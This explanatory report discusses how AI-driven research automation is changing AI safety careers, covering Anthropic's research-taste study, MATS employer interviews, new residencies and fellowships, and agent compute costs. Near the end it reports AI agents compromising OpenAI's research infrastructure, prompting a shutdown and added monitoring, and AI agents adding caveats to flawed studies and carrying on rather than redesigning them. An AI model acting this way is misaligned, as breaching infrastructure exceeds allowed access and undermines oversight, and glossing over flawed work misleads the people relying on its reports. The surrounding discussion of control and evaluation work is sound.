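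Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a faster change on smaller decisions. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, then asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows improvement, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment overall, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. Anthropic suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire.

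In December 2026, skill at choosing questions still seems scarce, while skill at choosing experiments toward a measurable goal is much less so. How long this will last is very uncertain. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and wins an extension will finish 9 to 15 months later. If the compute multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow 8-fold to 32-fold in that time. That trend covers less than a year of models and may not continue, but it makes it risky to train for a skill that is valuable only because AI currently lacks it.

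### What employers predicted

Employers expected much of this before the 2026 results came out. In MATS's late-2025 interviews, organizations predicted that demand for junior technical execution would fall within two to five years. They expected to place more value on research taste, strategic judgment, working with people, and directing AI systems. Most of the technical organizations also thought connectors, who create new agendas, would become more valuable within two years.

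Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than junior ones. According to MATS, experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the system how to fix it. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. Automation can therefore raise the standard for new hires, even though it makes the work easier to produce.

These forecasts summarize impressions from 23 interviews, and hiring plans can change quickly. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings on talent needs had held up, but thought the three types of researcher still made sense. It said AI companies still wanted iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, but that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. The companies were increasingly looking for iterators with exceptional taste, or people who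 could do both jobs.

Employers that stop hiring juniors may worsen the shortage of senior supervisors. Iterators develop research taste partly by running experiments, and they lose that practice if an organization gives all its experiments to AI agents.

### Residencies and new tracks

Anthropic has responded most directly, with a new Residency for professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and staff-level engineers who want to move into AI research, with or without a background in machine learning. Anthropic says that as models improve, AI research increasingly depends on the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, which senior people often already have.

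Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The program hires residents for their ability to set research agendas, but they initially work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined.

The MATS Residency offers more independence and lasts from 6 to 24 months. It has three tracks:

- Bridge is for experienced people from neighboring fields who need time to build a record in AI safety. It also takes MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company.
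- Anchor is a two-year staff position for researchers, including evaluators, who want to develop their own agenda without doing a PhD or postdoc.
- Incubation is for people starting a new research agenda or organization.

MATS plans to accept up to 30 people a year into its Residency. The first are due to start in early 2027, so the program has no results yet. MATS justifies it by citing problems that take years of concentrated work, such as overseeing systems whose output people can't fully review. The Residency suits a job market that values independence and judgment, but MATS does not present it as a reaction to automation.

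The same caution applies to MATS's new fellowship tracks. It added a Founding and Field-Building track and a Biosecurity track in Autumn 2026, and both continue in Winter 2027. According to MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, the founding track exists because the field needs to grow quickly and is increasingly short of organizations. The biosecurity track includes pathogen detection, physical defenses, and tests of biological AI models for dangerous capabilities.

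Anthropic is also recruiting experts in fields other than machine learning. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises a four-month fellowship for people with doctorates or similar experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Part of the job is designing evaluations of how well Claude reasons about questions in their field that have no single checkable answer. Designing these evaluations requires expertise that most technical fellows don't have.

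Both organizations still take newcomers. MATS now runs three fellowship cohorts a year, and one recent cohort had about four times as many fellows as the Residency will take in a year. According to USC Viterbi's *apply today anthropic fellows program* (2026), Anthropic's January 2027 fellowship requires no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. Its main technical requirement is strong Python programming. This is an odd requirement when agents write most of the code, though programming skill may still help fellows spot the agents' mistakes.

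### The case that newcomers gain

Cheap experiments let a newcomer attempt much larger projects. A fellow did the study of ten flaws, which would have been far too big for one person to run by hand. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting chips. MATS allowed each Autumn 2026 fellow $8,000 a month for compute, enough for about 28 *TasteVal* runs by Opus 5.5.

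A fellow who can test ten ideas in a week gets more feedback on their judgment than one who spends that week debugging. This helps only if they predict the results and work out why their wrong predictions were wrong. Someone who just asks an agent for the next experiment may finish a good paper but learn very little.

AI research agents also need testing and containment. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down its training service. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, then attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Control and evaluation fellows practice this kind of work, and a company that runs more agents will probably need more of it.

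Safety research done by AI needs checking as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in such research are likely to be harder to spot than human errors, and could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI was trying to deceive them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude produces.

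More checking does not necessarily mean more jobs for newcomers, however. The junior engineers whom employers described were poor at checking, and AI systems can do some of it. Anthropic estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats to their papers and carried on when they needed to redesign their studies. Newcomers who learn only to find faults may soon face the same competition as those who learn only to write code. Those who can also tell when a fault is serious enough to start again have a skill that these agents lacked.
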